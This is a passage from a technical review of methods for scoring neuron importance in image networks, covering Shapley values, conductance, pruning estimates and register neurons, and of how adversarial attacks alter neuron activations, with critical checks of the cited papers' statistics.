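Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this idea to whole convolutional networks. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ neurons and $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ are intact, the score of neuron $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is the gain from adding neuron $i$ to a partial network. The formula averages this gain over all partial networks of the same size, then over all sizes. Ordinary ablation measures this gain for just one partial network, the one missing only neuron $i$. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) treats the Shapley value as a generalisation of removing neurons one at a time.

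The Shapley value divides a network's whole performance among its neurons, and it is the only way of doing so that meets three conditions. A neuron that never changes the performance gets zero, neurons that are interchangeable in every partial network get equal scores, and a neuron's score for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its scores for each.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a large network. Inception-v3, the ImageNet network that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its final layer and so $2^{17216}$ partial networks. They estimated the scores as follows:

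1. Put all the filters in a random order and remove them one after another, replacing each filter's output with its average over a set of pictures. Credit each filter with the performance lost when it goes, and average these losses over many random orders.
2. Stop early. Once performance falls below a set threshold, treat the network as dead and give the remaining filters zero for that order.
3. Keep a confidence interval for each filter, and continue sampling only those whose interval still contains the 100th-highest score. The others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100.

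In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the third step cut the number of samples for most filters from about 100,000 to under 10,000. The resulting ranking had a 0.988 correlation with the ranking from plain sampling.

The even split between A and B does not hold in a network this large. Suppose the network stops working once a tenth of its filters have been removed. An irreplaceable filter earns credit only if it is removed before that point, which happens in 10% of removal orders. A filter with a perfect duplicate earns credit only if both are removed before that point and the duplicate goes first, which happens in about 0.5% of orders. If losing the pair does as much damage as losing the irreplaceable filter, each member of the pair scores a twentieth as much as that filter, instead of half as much. Shapley values can therefore still underrate neurons that have a backup.

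### How few filters carry the accuracy

Ghorbani and Zou tested the ranking by removing the top filters together. Inception-v3 classified 74% of the test pictures correctly when intact, 38% without its top 10 filters and 8% without its top 20. Removing the top 30, or 0.2% of the total, reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

The critical filters in early layers responded to simple properties such as white, black or vertical stripes, while those in later layers responded to properties such as how colourful or crowded a picture is. More of the top 100 filters were in early layers than in late ones, so part of the difference in importance is between layers rather than within them.

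Ranking filters separately for each class identified different filters. For four classes, including zebras and dumbbells, Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by their contribution to the share of that class's pictures that the network recognised. They left out the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 of the rest severely damaged recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. One critical filter for zebras responded to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responded to people with bare arms, presumably because dumbbells are often photographed in someone's hands. Removing filters in Shapley order damaged recognition of the chosen class more than removing them in order of ablation score, weight size or strength of response.

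Training can make a network less dependent on its top filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained the smaller network again, this time with 50% dropout on its filters. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and removing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, did little damage. But removing its top 30 still destroyed its performance, so the remaining filters could not adequately replace them, even after training that encourages redundancy.

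### Filters that an attack depends on

Because any performance measure can be used, Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters by how much they help an attacker. Their measure was the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on clean pictures. The attack was targeted PGD with a perturbation size of 16 and a randomly chosen wrong class as the target for each picture. After they removed the 16 highest-scoring filters, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%.

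This result overstates how well removing the filters protects the network, because the attacker had prepared the pictures for the intact network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are gone can still fool the altered network. Attacks prepared on other networks, without access to this one, became 37% less successful on average.

The attack scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the scores for ordinary accuracy, which Ghorbani and Zou take as a sign that the filters interact differently on attacked pictures. But their attack measure subtracts clean accuracy, and the Shapley score for a difference between two measures equals the difference between their Shapley scores. A filter's importance for clean accuracy therefore automatically lowers its attack score. A ranking based on the attack's success alone would probably agree more closely with the accuracy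 ranking.

### Conductance

Shapley values describe a neuron's contribution over many pictures. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) proposed a score for a single prediction. The score builds on integrated gradients, a method for dividing a prediction among the pixels of a picture. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and fades in the picture $x$ in small steps. At each step it calculates how the class score $F$ responds to each pixel, and it adds up these effects.

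A pixel can affect the class score only through the neurons of the layers in between. The conductance of neuron $y$ is the part of the effect that passes through it:

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,(x_i - x'_i)\; d\alpha$$

Here $i$ runs over the pixels, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 for the black image to 1 for the full image. Both derivatives are taken at the partly faded-in image, $(1-\alpha)x' + \alpha x$. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed a much easier way to compute the same number, without going through the pixels. Their method multiplies the change in the neuron's activation at each step by the effect of that activation on the class score, then adds up the products.

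The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the scores for the picture and the baseline. Conductance can also credit redundant neurons. Suppose the activations of A and B both rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the picture fades in, and the class score is their sum, capped at 1. For the full picture, removing either neuron or slightly changing its activation leaves the score at 1. But the score reached its cap halfway through the fade, when each neuron had contributed 0.5, so each has a conductance of 0.5.

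Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet pictures and a GoogLeNet with 5,484 filters. They compared the scores of the top 10 filters for each picture with how far the predicted class's score fell when they removed each filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.07 for plain activation and 0.92 for activation multiplied by the gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the class score responds to a small change in the activation. The researchers discount the 0.92 because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. That is reasonable, but it also means that the 0.79 is little evidence of whether conductance correctly scores filters that the removal test misjudges.

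Their other tests do not have this problem. When they removed filters in order of conductance, the prediction changed after 3.7 removals on average, and only three of the 100 pictures needed more than ten. They also chose filters for telling apart five classes, such as five kinds of boat, and trained a simple classifier on only those filters. Over four such tasks, five filters chosen by conductance gave 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for activation times gradient and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, conductance and activation times gradient were closer, at 88% and 84%.

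Ghorbani and Zou compared conductance with Shapley values as ways to rank filters in Inception-v3. They had to remove twice as many filters when ranking by conductance before the network's accuracy fell to chance. For carousels, removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy to 64% with conductance and 20% with Shapley values. This is partly because the methods have different purposes. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values directly from the performance of networks with filters removed, while conductance explains the predictions of the intact network.

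### Cheaper predictors of importance

Engineers who shrink networks must repeatedly score thousands of neurons, so they look for faster substitutes for ablation. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) tested several. They removed each filter in turn, ranked the filters by the absolute change in the loss, and compared this ranking with those from the faster methods. The table shows the rank correlations within layers. Its Taylor score estimates the change in loss by multiplying a filter's activation by the gradient of the loss.

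| Network and pictures | Weight norm | Average activation | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| AlexNet, retrained on birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, retrained on flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16, retrained on birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, retrained on flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Weight norm did nearly as well as the Taylor score on ImageNet but poorly after retraining, probably because a filter that was useful for ImageNet keeps large weights even if it is useless for recognizing flowers. In the VGG-16 network for recognizing birds, importance tended to decline with depth, but it also varied within layers. Every layer had some filters that ranked high among all 4,224 and others that ranked low.

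*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on three newer ImageNet networks with an improved Taylor score. Within layers, the score's average rank correlation with ablation was 0.85 to 0.97, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for weight norm.

Weight norm is a flawed measure of importance because it can change without changing any prediction. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but makes the neuron's weight norm and average activation ten times as large. The Taylor score does not change, because the activation grows tenfold and the gradient shrinks tenfold. Weight norm works as well as it does only because training tends not to produce neurons scaled this unevenly. Zhou and colleagues'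 finding that weight norm tracked accuracy drops in AlexNet may therefore not hold for other networks.

Information measures avoid this flaw if they record only whether a neuron is active. Amjad and colleagues did this with mutual information and two other measures. Entropy is highest for a neuron that is active on half of the pictures. Kullback–Leibler selectivity is

$$\max_y D_{KL}\big(P(T \mid Y=y)\,\|\,P(T)\big)$$

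where $T$ is the neuron's state and $Y$ the class. It is high if the neuron behaves very differently on at least one class than on pictures in general. Within a layer, entropy was a weaker guide than mutual information to which neurons the network could spare, since a neuron can vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the class. Selectivity failed in one layer of a network for pictures of clothing, where removing the least selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones. Amjad and colleagues also warn that every neuron in a layer might be most selective for the same easy class, in which case the measure would ignore what the other classes need.

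Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, tried to measure redundancy itself. They generated an image that activates a chosen neuron as much as possible while activating the rest of the layer as little as possible. Representative substitution is the share of neurons in the layer that nevertheless respond to this image more strongly than the chosen neuron does:

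$$RS(i) = \frac{\text{number of neurons with activation} > a_i}{\text{number of neurons in the layer}}$$

A score of 0 means that no other neuron responds as strongly. In the early layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, class-selective neurons had high scores. The researchers concluded that other neurons can replace the selective ones, which would explain why Morcos and colleagues could remove them with little damage. But the link between selectivity and score weakened with depth and did not appear in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The study did not remove neurons to check that those with high scores are dispensable. Like weight norm, the score depends on the scale of each neuron's activations, so a neuron may appear to replace others only because its values are large.

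### Register neurons in vision transformers

In many vision transformers, a few tokens have much larger values than the rest and draw most of the attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. These tokens usually belong to plain background patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) showed that training a model with registers, which are extra tokens that don't represent any part of the image, moves the large values out of the image patches.

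In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers to a few neurons. A neuron here is one unit in the small fully connected networks that process each token separately. In a version of CLIP, fewer than 10 neurons in the layer where the outliers emerged were consistently very active on them. To find such "register neurons" automatically, the team averaged each neuron's activation over the outlier positions and kept the neurons with the highest averages.

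They then copied each register neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier appeared at the new position. Doing the same with random neurons had almost no effect, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' activations. The experiment also worked in DINOv2, a model trained without labels, where they used 45 neurons.

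When Jiang and colleagues moved the register neurons' activity to an extra token outside the picture, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%, but it fell by about 20% when they set those neurons to zero instead. In DINOv2, moving the activity also helped with finding objects without labels, raising the share of correctly located objects in one collection from 32.2% to 53.8%.

Moving the activity onto part of a picture hides that part from the model. This can counter typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. Changing about 0.02% of the neurons lowered the attacks' success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, nearly the same result as covering the text in the picture.

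Register neurons have a role beyond responding to particular image features. They help to organise the model's computation, and Jiang and colleagues note that matching their activations to image features could not reveal this. A method like Network Dissection would at best label them as detectors of plain background.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) suggests that registers, like neurons, can compensate for one another's loss. The study replaced the four registers of a DINOv2 model with their averages, one at a time. The model could spare about one, but when it lost more, outliers reappeared among the image patches.

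Some parts of a model that handles pictures depend on more neurons than others. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) examined InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder failed only after the researchers silenced 8 to 26% of the neurons, while the component that passes image information to the language model failed after 0.3 to 1.6%. These figures are upper limits, since a better ranking of neurons might find smaller groups that do the same damage.

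### Why there is no single ranking

Shapley values and conductance both identify small groups of filters whose removal changes predictions, and both give high scores to some filters that respond to simple properties such as colour. Within a layer, the Taylor score ranks filters in much the same order as ablation does.

They disagree most about neurons that depend on each other. Compare the opening example with a network that reaches 90% only if A and B are both present, and otherwise 10%:

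| Score for each neuron | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when it is removed | 0 points | 80 points |
| Shapley value | 40 points | 40 points |
| Information about the class | can be high | can be zero |

Ablation tests whether the network can do without a neuron in its current state, while the Shapley value gives the neuron a share of the total credit. Both are valid, but a Shapley value of 40 could come from either of the two networks.

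Scores can also disagree about neurons with a constant output. Such a neuron has zero conductance because its output doesn't change as the picture fades in, and zero mutual information because its output carries no information about the class. Its Shapley value is also zero if its output is replaced by its average. Yet setting the output to zero could ruin the network if later layers rely on the constant. Register neurons may be a partial example, since the model depended on their activity being present somewhere, but the exact location didn't matter.

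Rankings also change with the task. In a network that guesses people's gender from photographs, Ghorbani and Zou found filters with negative scores for accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing them raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and only slightly lowered it on the original test pictures.

A neuron that matters now may not matter after retraining. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024), the size of the removed weights had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the accuracy of the retrained network. That is too close to zero to support removing small weights first, although the paper interprets the negative sign as support. The correlation for the Taylor score was positive, the opposite of what a useful score would give. In *An Effective Information Theoretic Framework for Channel Pruning* (2024), four object-detection networks scored 1.8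 to 3.3 points higher when the researchers chose the channels to remove by Shapley value instead of weight norm.

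## Comparing each neuron's response to clean and attacked images

If neurons in the same layer differ in role and importance, an adversarial attack may work through some of them more than others. Researchers can check this by running a clean picture and its attacked version through the network and comparing each neuron's responses. This can also show whether a neuron keeps its role on attacked pictures, and whether the neurons whose responses change most are the ones that produce the wrong answer.

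### Whether neurons keep their roles

In 2017, Dong and colleagues tested whether a neuron that responds to bird heads in clean pictures still does so in attacked ones. They made ten attacked copies of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, each targeting one of the ten least likely classes. They optimised every copy to fool an AlexNet, a VGG-16 and an 18-layer ResNet at once. For each neuron, they then collected the 500 clean pictures and 5,000 attacked ones that activated it most, which is 1% of each set.

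In the last pooling layer of VGG-16, the clean images that most activated neuron 147 showed bird heads. The attacked images that most activated it showed all sorts of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. Attacked images of birds, which the network classified as something else, did not activate it strongly.

To measure this over all neurons, the team recorded which classes a neuron's top pictures came from. Let $p$ be the list of class shares for the clean pictures and $q$ the list for the attacked ones. Their similarity is

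$$\text{CS} = \frac{p^T C q}{\sqrt{p^T C p}\,\sqrt{q^T C q}}, \qquad C_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/2}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The matrix $C$ gives partial credit for related classes. Classes two steps apart count as 14% alike, and classes four steps apart as practically unrelated. Dong and colleagues calculated the similarity once with the attacked pictures' original classes and once with their target classes. The more a neuron's clean pictures were concentrated on a few related classes, the less its attacked pictures resembled them in content, and the more they resembled them in target class.

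Whole layers showed the same shift. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an attacked picture was on average 1.26 times as far from clean pictures of its own class as those pictures were from each other. Its distance to clean pictures of the target class was 0.73 times the usual distance between the two classes.

Dong and colleagues concluded that such neurons "do not truly detect" objects, and instead respond to patches that help tell classes apart. The first claim is too strong. The fully connected layers of VGG-16 receive only the output of the last pooling layer, so an attacker who wants the answer "bird" has to make that output look like a bird's. If the network normally relies on neuron 147 to recognise birds, raising that neuron's activation is an obvious way to do this. The experiment shows that a label based on photographs does not predict the neuron's response to images optimised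 to mislead the network. It provides little evidence about whether the label is right for photographs.

In a shorter version of the paper from 2019, Dong and colleagues applied Network Dissection to clean and attacked pictures from Broden. These are the shares of neurons that matched an object:

| Network | Standard training, clean | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
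|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 11.3% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 33.8% | 6.8% |

The adversarial training also penalized differences between the last convolutional layer's outputs on a clean picture and on its attacked version. This training preserved many more object detectors in VGG-16 but hardly any in ResNet-18. It worked better for textures, where the share of matching neurons in the attacked ResNet-18 was 15.0%, compared with 4.3% after standard training.

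### The neurons that an attack changes most

Dong and colleagues started from a neuron's role, while Bau and colleagues started from its importance, using the VGG-16 trained on Places365 whose neurons they had already ranked by ablation. Bau and colleagues made the network classify a picture of a ski resort as a "bedroom" using the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a very small change to the image that produces a chosen wrong answer.

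Among the four neurons most important for each of the two classes, those for snow, mountains, houses and trees had become less active, while those for beds, people's heads and sofas had become more active in parts of the picture that contained none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked pictures with various target classes, the neurons whose peak activation changed most were those most important to the original class and the target class.

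The ranking came from removing neurons and testing the network on clean pictures, so the attacks had no influence on it. The attacks mostly changed the responses of the neurons that the network normally uses to recognise the two classes, although they could in principle have produced the same wrong answer through neurons that matter little for ordinary pictures.

Bau and colleagues measured the change in absolute terms, so some neurons could rank high on both lists simply because their outputs are large. A neuron with large activations has more room to change, and removing it takes more input away from the layers above.

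### Neuron sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues turned the comparison into a score for every neuron in every layer. The sensitivity of neuron $m$ is

$$\sigma_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|F^m(x_i) - F^m(x'_i)\|_1}{\dim F^m(x_i)}$$

Here $F^m(x_i)$ is the neuron's activation map for clean picture $i$, $x'_i$ is the attacked version, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The numerator adds up the absolute changes at all positions, and the denominator is the number of positions. If a map of four values goes from 0, 1, 0, 3 to 2, 1, 0, 0, the absolute changes are 2, 0, 0 and 3, so the sensitivity for this pair is 5/4, or 1.25. Increases and decreases count equally, so a response that moves to another part of the picture adds to the sensitivity even if its average strength stays the same.

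A layer's sensitive neurons are those with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues took the top 20 in some experiments and the top 10% in others. They argued that these neurons contribute most to the network's mistakes under attack, and later used the sensitive neurons to train more robust networks.

To test this, they needed a separate measure of how much a neuron contributes to a mistake. They used the layer just before the class scores, where the contribution of neuron $m$ to target class $y$ is its activation multiplied by its weight:

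$$\varphi_m = F^m(x')\, W_{m,y}$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the neuron's importance. Because the last layer only adds up such terms, $\varphi_m$ is exactly how much the target class's score would fall if the neuron's output were zero. It measures the effect on one class score for attacked images, so it differs from the accuracy drops in the ablation studies.

They tested a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes. For each target class, they attacked images from all the other classes with targeted PGD and kept those that the network then classified as the target. Across all neurons in the layer, the Spearman correlation between sensitivity and importance ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and averaged 0.428. On ImageNet, the correlation was above 0.35 for more than 85% of the classes and above 0.40 for more than half.

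A correlation of 0.428 means one ranking accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Many neurons therefore changed a lot without adding much to the wrong class's score, or changed little but added a lot to it.

### A similarity score that does not add up

Zhang and colleagues also compared only the tops of the two rankings. For each attacked picture, the 20 most important neurons received between 20 and 1 votes according to rank, and the 20 neurons with the most votes over all pictures became the important neurons for that target class. The team compared this list with the 20 most sensitive neurons using the Levenshtein distance $\omega$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. They converted it into a similarity:

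$$S = 1 - \frac{\omega}{|a| + |b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the lists. They report values from 0.46 to 0.72 for CIFAR-10, with an average of 0.554.

The lowest value is impossible under the printed definition, because two lists of 20 with nothing in common need at most 20 substitutions, which gives 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. An average of 0.554 would be close to that minimum. It would correspond to about 18 edits, so as few as two or three neurons might have appeared in the same order in both lists.

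Some versions of the distance count a substitution as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Two lists of 20 with no neurons in common are then 40 edits apart, and the similarity runs from 0 to 1. The similarity is the fraction of each list that also appears in the other in the same order, so 0.554 would mean that about 11 of the 20 neurons match. That would be a substantial overlap, because two random lists of 20 from a layer of 512 would share fewer than one neuron on average.

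Even this reading does not explain all the numbers. With lists of 20, the overlap for a single class must be a multiple of 0.05, so it cannot be 0.46 or 0.72. Lists of 50 could produce both values (23/50 and 36/50), but the paper gives the length as 20. If Zhang and colleagues did count substitutions as two edits, the overlap is probably about half, but the Spearman correlation is the safer figure to cite.

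### How much of the correlation is built in

Some correlation between sensitivity and importance would appear even if sensitive neurons had no special part in the network's weakness to attack.

One source is the size of the activations. Sensitivity is a difference between two activations, and importance is an activation multiplied by a weight. If two neurons have similar weights but one has outputs ten times as large, that neuron will tend to score higher on both measures.

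Another is the goal of the attack. To make the network answer "bird", the attacker has to raise the bird score relative to the others. The obvious way is to raise the activations of neurons with large positive weights for birds. Since the original pictures show other things, many of these neurons start near zero. If a neuron goes from 0 to 3, its change is 3 and its importance is 3 times its weight, so both measures use the same number.

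The attack also suppresses neurons that support the original class. These neurons change a great deal but contribute little to the target, which lowers the correlation. The correlation of 0.428 is therefore the net result of several effects, and by itself it doesn't show how strong each one is.

A useful control, which Zhang and colleagues did not run, would replace each attacked picture with an ordinary photograph of the target class. The neurons that feed the bird score, for example, would also respond very differently to a photograph of a truck and one of a bird, and would contribute most to the bird answer. If the correlation were just as high in this control, it would reflect how the network represents classes in general.

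Their pictures of what neurons respond to have a similar weakness. After an attack, the regions that activated the most sensitive neurons moved to backgrounds and other irrelevant places, while those for the least sensitive neurons stayed in place. But the team had chosen the least sensitive neurons because their activation maps barely changed, so this result was almost guaranteed.

### How the change grows through the layers

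To compare layers, Zhang and colleagues divided the change in each neuron's output by the size of its clean output. They call the result the sensitivity ratio, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the clean output. For a VGG-16 under a PGD attack of size 8, the average ratio over sensitive neurons rose from 1.18 in the tenth convolutional layer to 1.88 in the thirteenth, so a tiny change to the pixels changed these neurons' outputs, on average, by more than the size of their clean outputs. Adversarial training reduced the two averages to 0.42 and 0.66.

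The paper attributes the growth to the step that replaces negative values with zero, because the ratio jumped after it, for example from 1.88 to 15.83 in the thirteenth layer. This cannot be right as it stands. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$|\max(0,a) - \max(0,b)| \le |a - b|$$

so the step can shrink a difference or leave it alone, but never enlarge it. The ratio jumps because the clean output shrinks even more. A neuron that is almost silent on a clean picture has a denominator close to zero, and a modest response to the attacked version then produces an enormous ratio. For the same reason, the sensitivity ratio would not be an ideal way to remove the effect of activation size from the correlation with importance.

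Zhang and colleagues also asked whether attacks with different targets change the same neurons. They compared the lists of sensitive neurons for ten target classes, using the average similarity between pairs of lists and the share of neurons common to all ten. The lists were very similar in early layers but differed a lot between targets in late layers. The team attributes this to early layers responding to edges and textures, which all classes share, and later layers responding to features specific to particular classes.

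Layer size explains a little of this pattern. Two random lists of 20 neurons would share about six in VGG-16's first layer, which has 64 neurons, but fewer than one in a layer of 512. Even in the small layer, though, all ten random lists would almost never share a neuron, so chance does not explain the overlap across all ten targets. More likely, a few early neurons have large outputs and change more than the rest under any attack. In late layers, the differences between targets fit Bau and colleagues' finding that attacks change the neurons important to the classes involved.

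### Turning down the sensitive neurons

The evidence so far is correlational. Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the CIFAR-10 network, multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor between 0 and 1. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of other neurons, chosen at random, and averaged the results of three runs.

Accuracy on clean pictures fell quickly as the sensitive neurons were scaled down, and collapsed at a factor of about 0.7. Scaling down the control neurons by the same amount had little effect. At a factor of 0.95, the two altered networks were about equally accurate on clean pictures, but the one with weakened sensitive neurons resisted attacks slightly better. This advantage disappeared at lower factors, because a network that can no longer classify clean pictures cannot classify attacked ones either.

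The collapse is good evidence that the sensitive neurons matter for ordinary predictions, and this evidence does not depend on the importance score. It is weaker evidence that they matter because they are sensitive. The sensitivity score favours neurons with large outputs, and multiplying a large output by 0.7 removes much more than multiplying a small one by 0.7. A fairer control would choose neurons with the same average activation but lower sensitivity.

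The effect may also have built up over several layers. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which layers they altered. If they scaled down sensitive neurons by a factor of 0.7 in all 13 convolutional layers, a signal that passed through sensitive neurons in every layer would shrink to $0.7^{13}$, or about 1% of its strength. Even with a factor of 0.95, it would lose almost half its strength.

The gain at 0.95 is small, and it could arise because an attack prepared for the intact network works less well on a slightly altered one, as Ghorbani and Zou's experiment with removed filters illustrated. The gain would be more convincing if Zhang and colleagues had prepared the attacks on the altered network, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

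### Attacks as interference between features

More recent work explains attacks without giving single neurons a special part. It builds on superposition, in which features have overlapping directions. If $h$ is the list of activations in a layer, and each feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

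The sum is interference from the other features. It is small in ordinary pictures, where few features occur together, but an attacker can choose which features to combine. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.2, raising every one of them by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature $j$ were fully present.

Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it in both directions on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They varied how rarely the features occurred, which controls how many features the network represents. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where features shared a dimension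 in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much in the standard networks as in the robust ones.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack for a small linear network that passes its input through a narrow layer before computing class scores. To move a picture from class $j$ to class $k$, the attacker should change the input by

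$$\delta \propto W_e^T (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights into the narrow layer and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions that the network uses to read the two classes. Every input whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$ changes, including inputs that belong to neither class. Attacks found by PGD closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The match alone is weak support for superposition, because the formula is simply the gradient of a linear network and would hold without any overlap between classes.

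Their experiments on the width of the narrow layer are more informative. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

### Evidence from image networks

Stevinson and colleagues then placed a narrow layer before the class scores of vision transformers. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for horses and raised the one for ships. They tested whether overlap between class directions predicts such side effects. For each successful attack, they correlated the change in each class's score with the overlap between that class's direction and $w_k - w_j$. They left out the original and target classes because the attack's goal fixes the signs of those changes, so including them would "trivially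 inflate the correlation". Zhang and colleagues did not take this precaution when they compared sensitivity and importance.

On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Part of the difference arises because two dimensions offer few ways to move from one class towards another, so successful attacks resemble each other. The correlation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.79, when the team used stronger weight decay instead of a narrow layer. Weight decay penalises large weights, and here it made the activations vary along fewer directions.

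These results explain which classes an attack affects along the way better than they explain why the network is vulnerable. As the narrow layer grew from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, leaving little interference between the classes, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability and that other causes exist. One could be interference between unlabelled features in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure.

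Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers with sparse autoencoders trained on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because activations that vary along fewer directions could also be easier to reconstruct. In the last stage of the network, PGD attacks increased the number of active autoencoder units per picture from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128. Interference would produce an increase like the one under PGD, but an autoencoder fitted to ordinary pictures might also need more units to describe any unusual activation.

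If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They counted a layer's effective features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all autoencoder activation that belongs to unit $i$. Four equally active units count as four features. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

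Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features in networks that distinguished two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in some networks that distinguished ten. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many. A network can therefore become more robust even as its superposition increases.

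This does not necessarily conflict with Gorton and Lewis. Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features on hard tasks, and ImageNet is a hard task for a ResNet-18. The two teams also measured different things, and the count of effective features depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder. But the results show that less superposition does not always mean more robustness.

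### Whether the neuron is the right unit

The superposition account weakens the case for studying attacks neuron by neuron. If an attacker moves the activations along a direction that combines hundreds of neurons, each neuron's sensitivity measures only its own part of that movement, and small parts can add up. Suppose all 512 neurons in a layer have a weight of 0.2 for the target class, and an attack raises the 51 most sensitive neurons by 0.2 each and the other 461 by 0.05 each. The sensitive neurons add 51 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 2.0, to the target's score, and the rest add 461 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 4.6. An analysis of only the top 10% would miss more than two-thirds of the effect.

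Real attacks may be concentrated in fewer neurons than that. Bau and colleagues found the largest changes in the few neurons most important to the classes involved, and Fong and Vedaldi had found that the direction for a concept relies mostly on neurons that already respond to it. An attack along a bird direction would then change bird neurons most, so it would be correct to describe it either as a shift along that direction or as a change in those neurons.

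The experiments on superposition do not settle how concentrated the changes are. The narrow layers that Stevinson and colleagues added do not replace negative values with zero, so there is no reason to expect individual neurons in those layers to be special. For ordinary layers, they offer only a preliminary study that uses autoencoders on a CLIP model. When they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, between 89% and 99% of the attacks still worked, depending on the layer. The autoencoder's units therefore preserve most of what makes an attack succeed, but the researchers did not identify which units are responsible.

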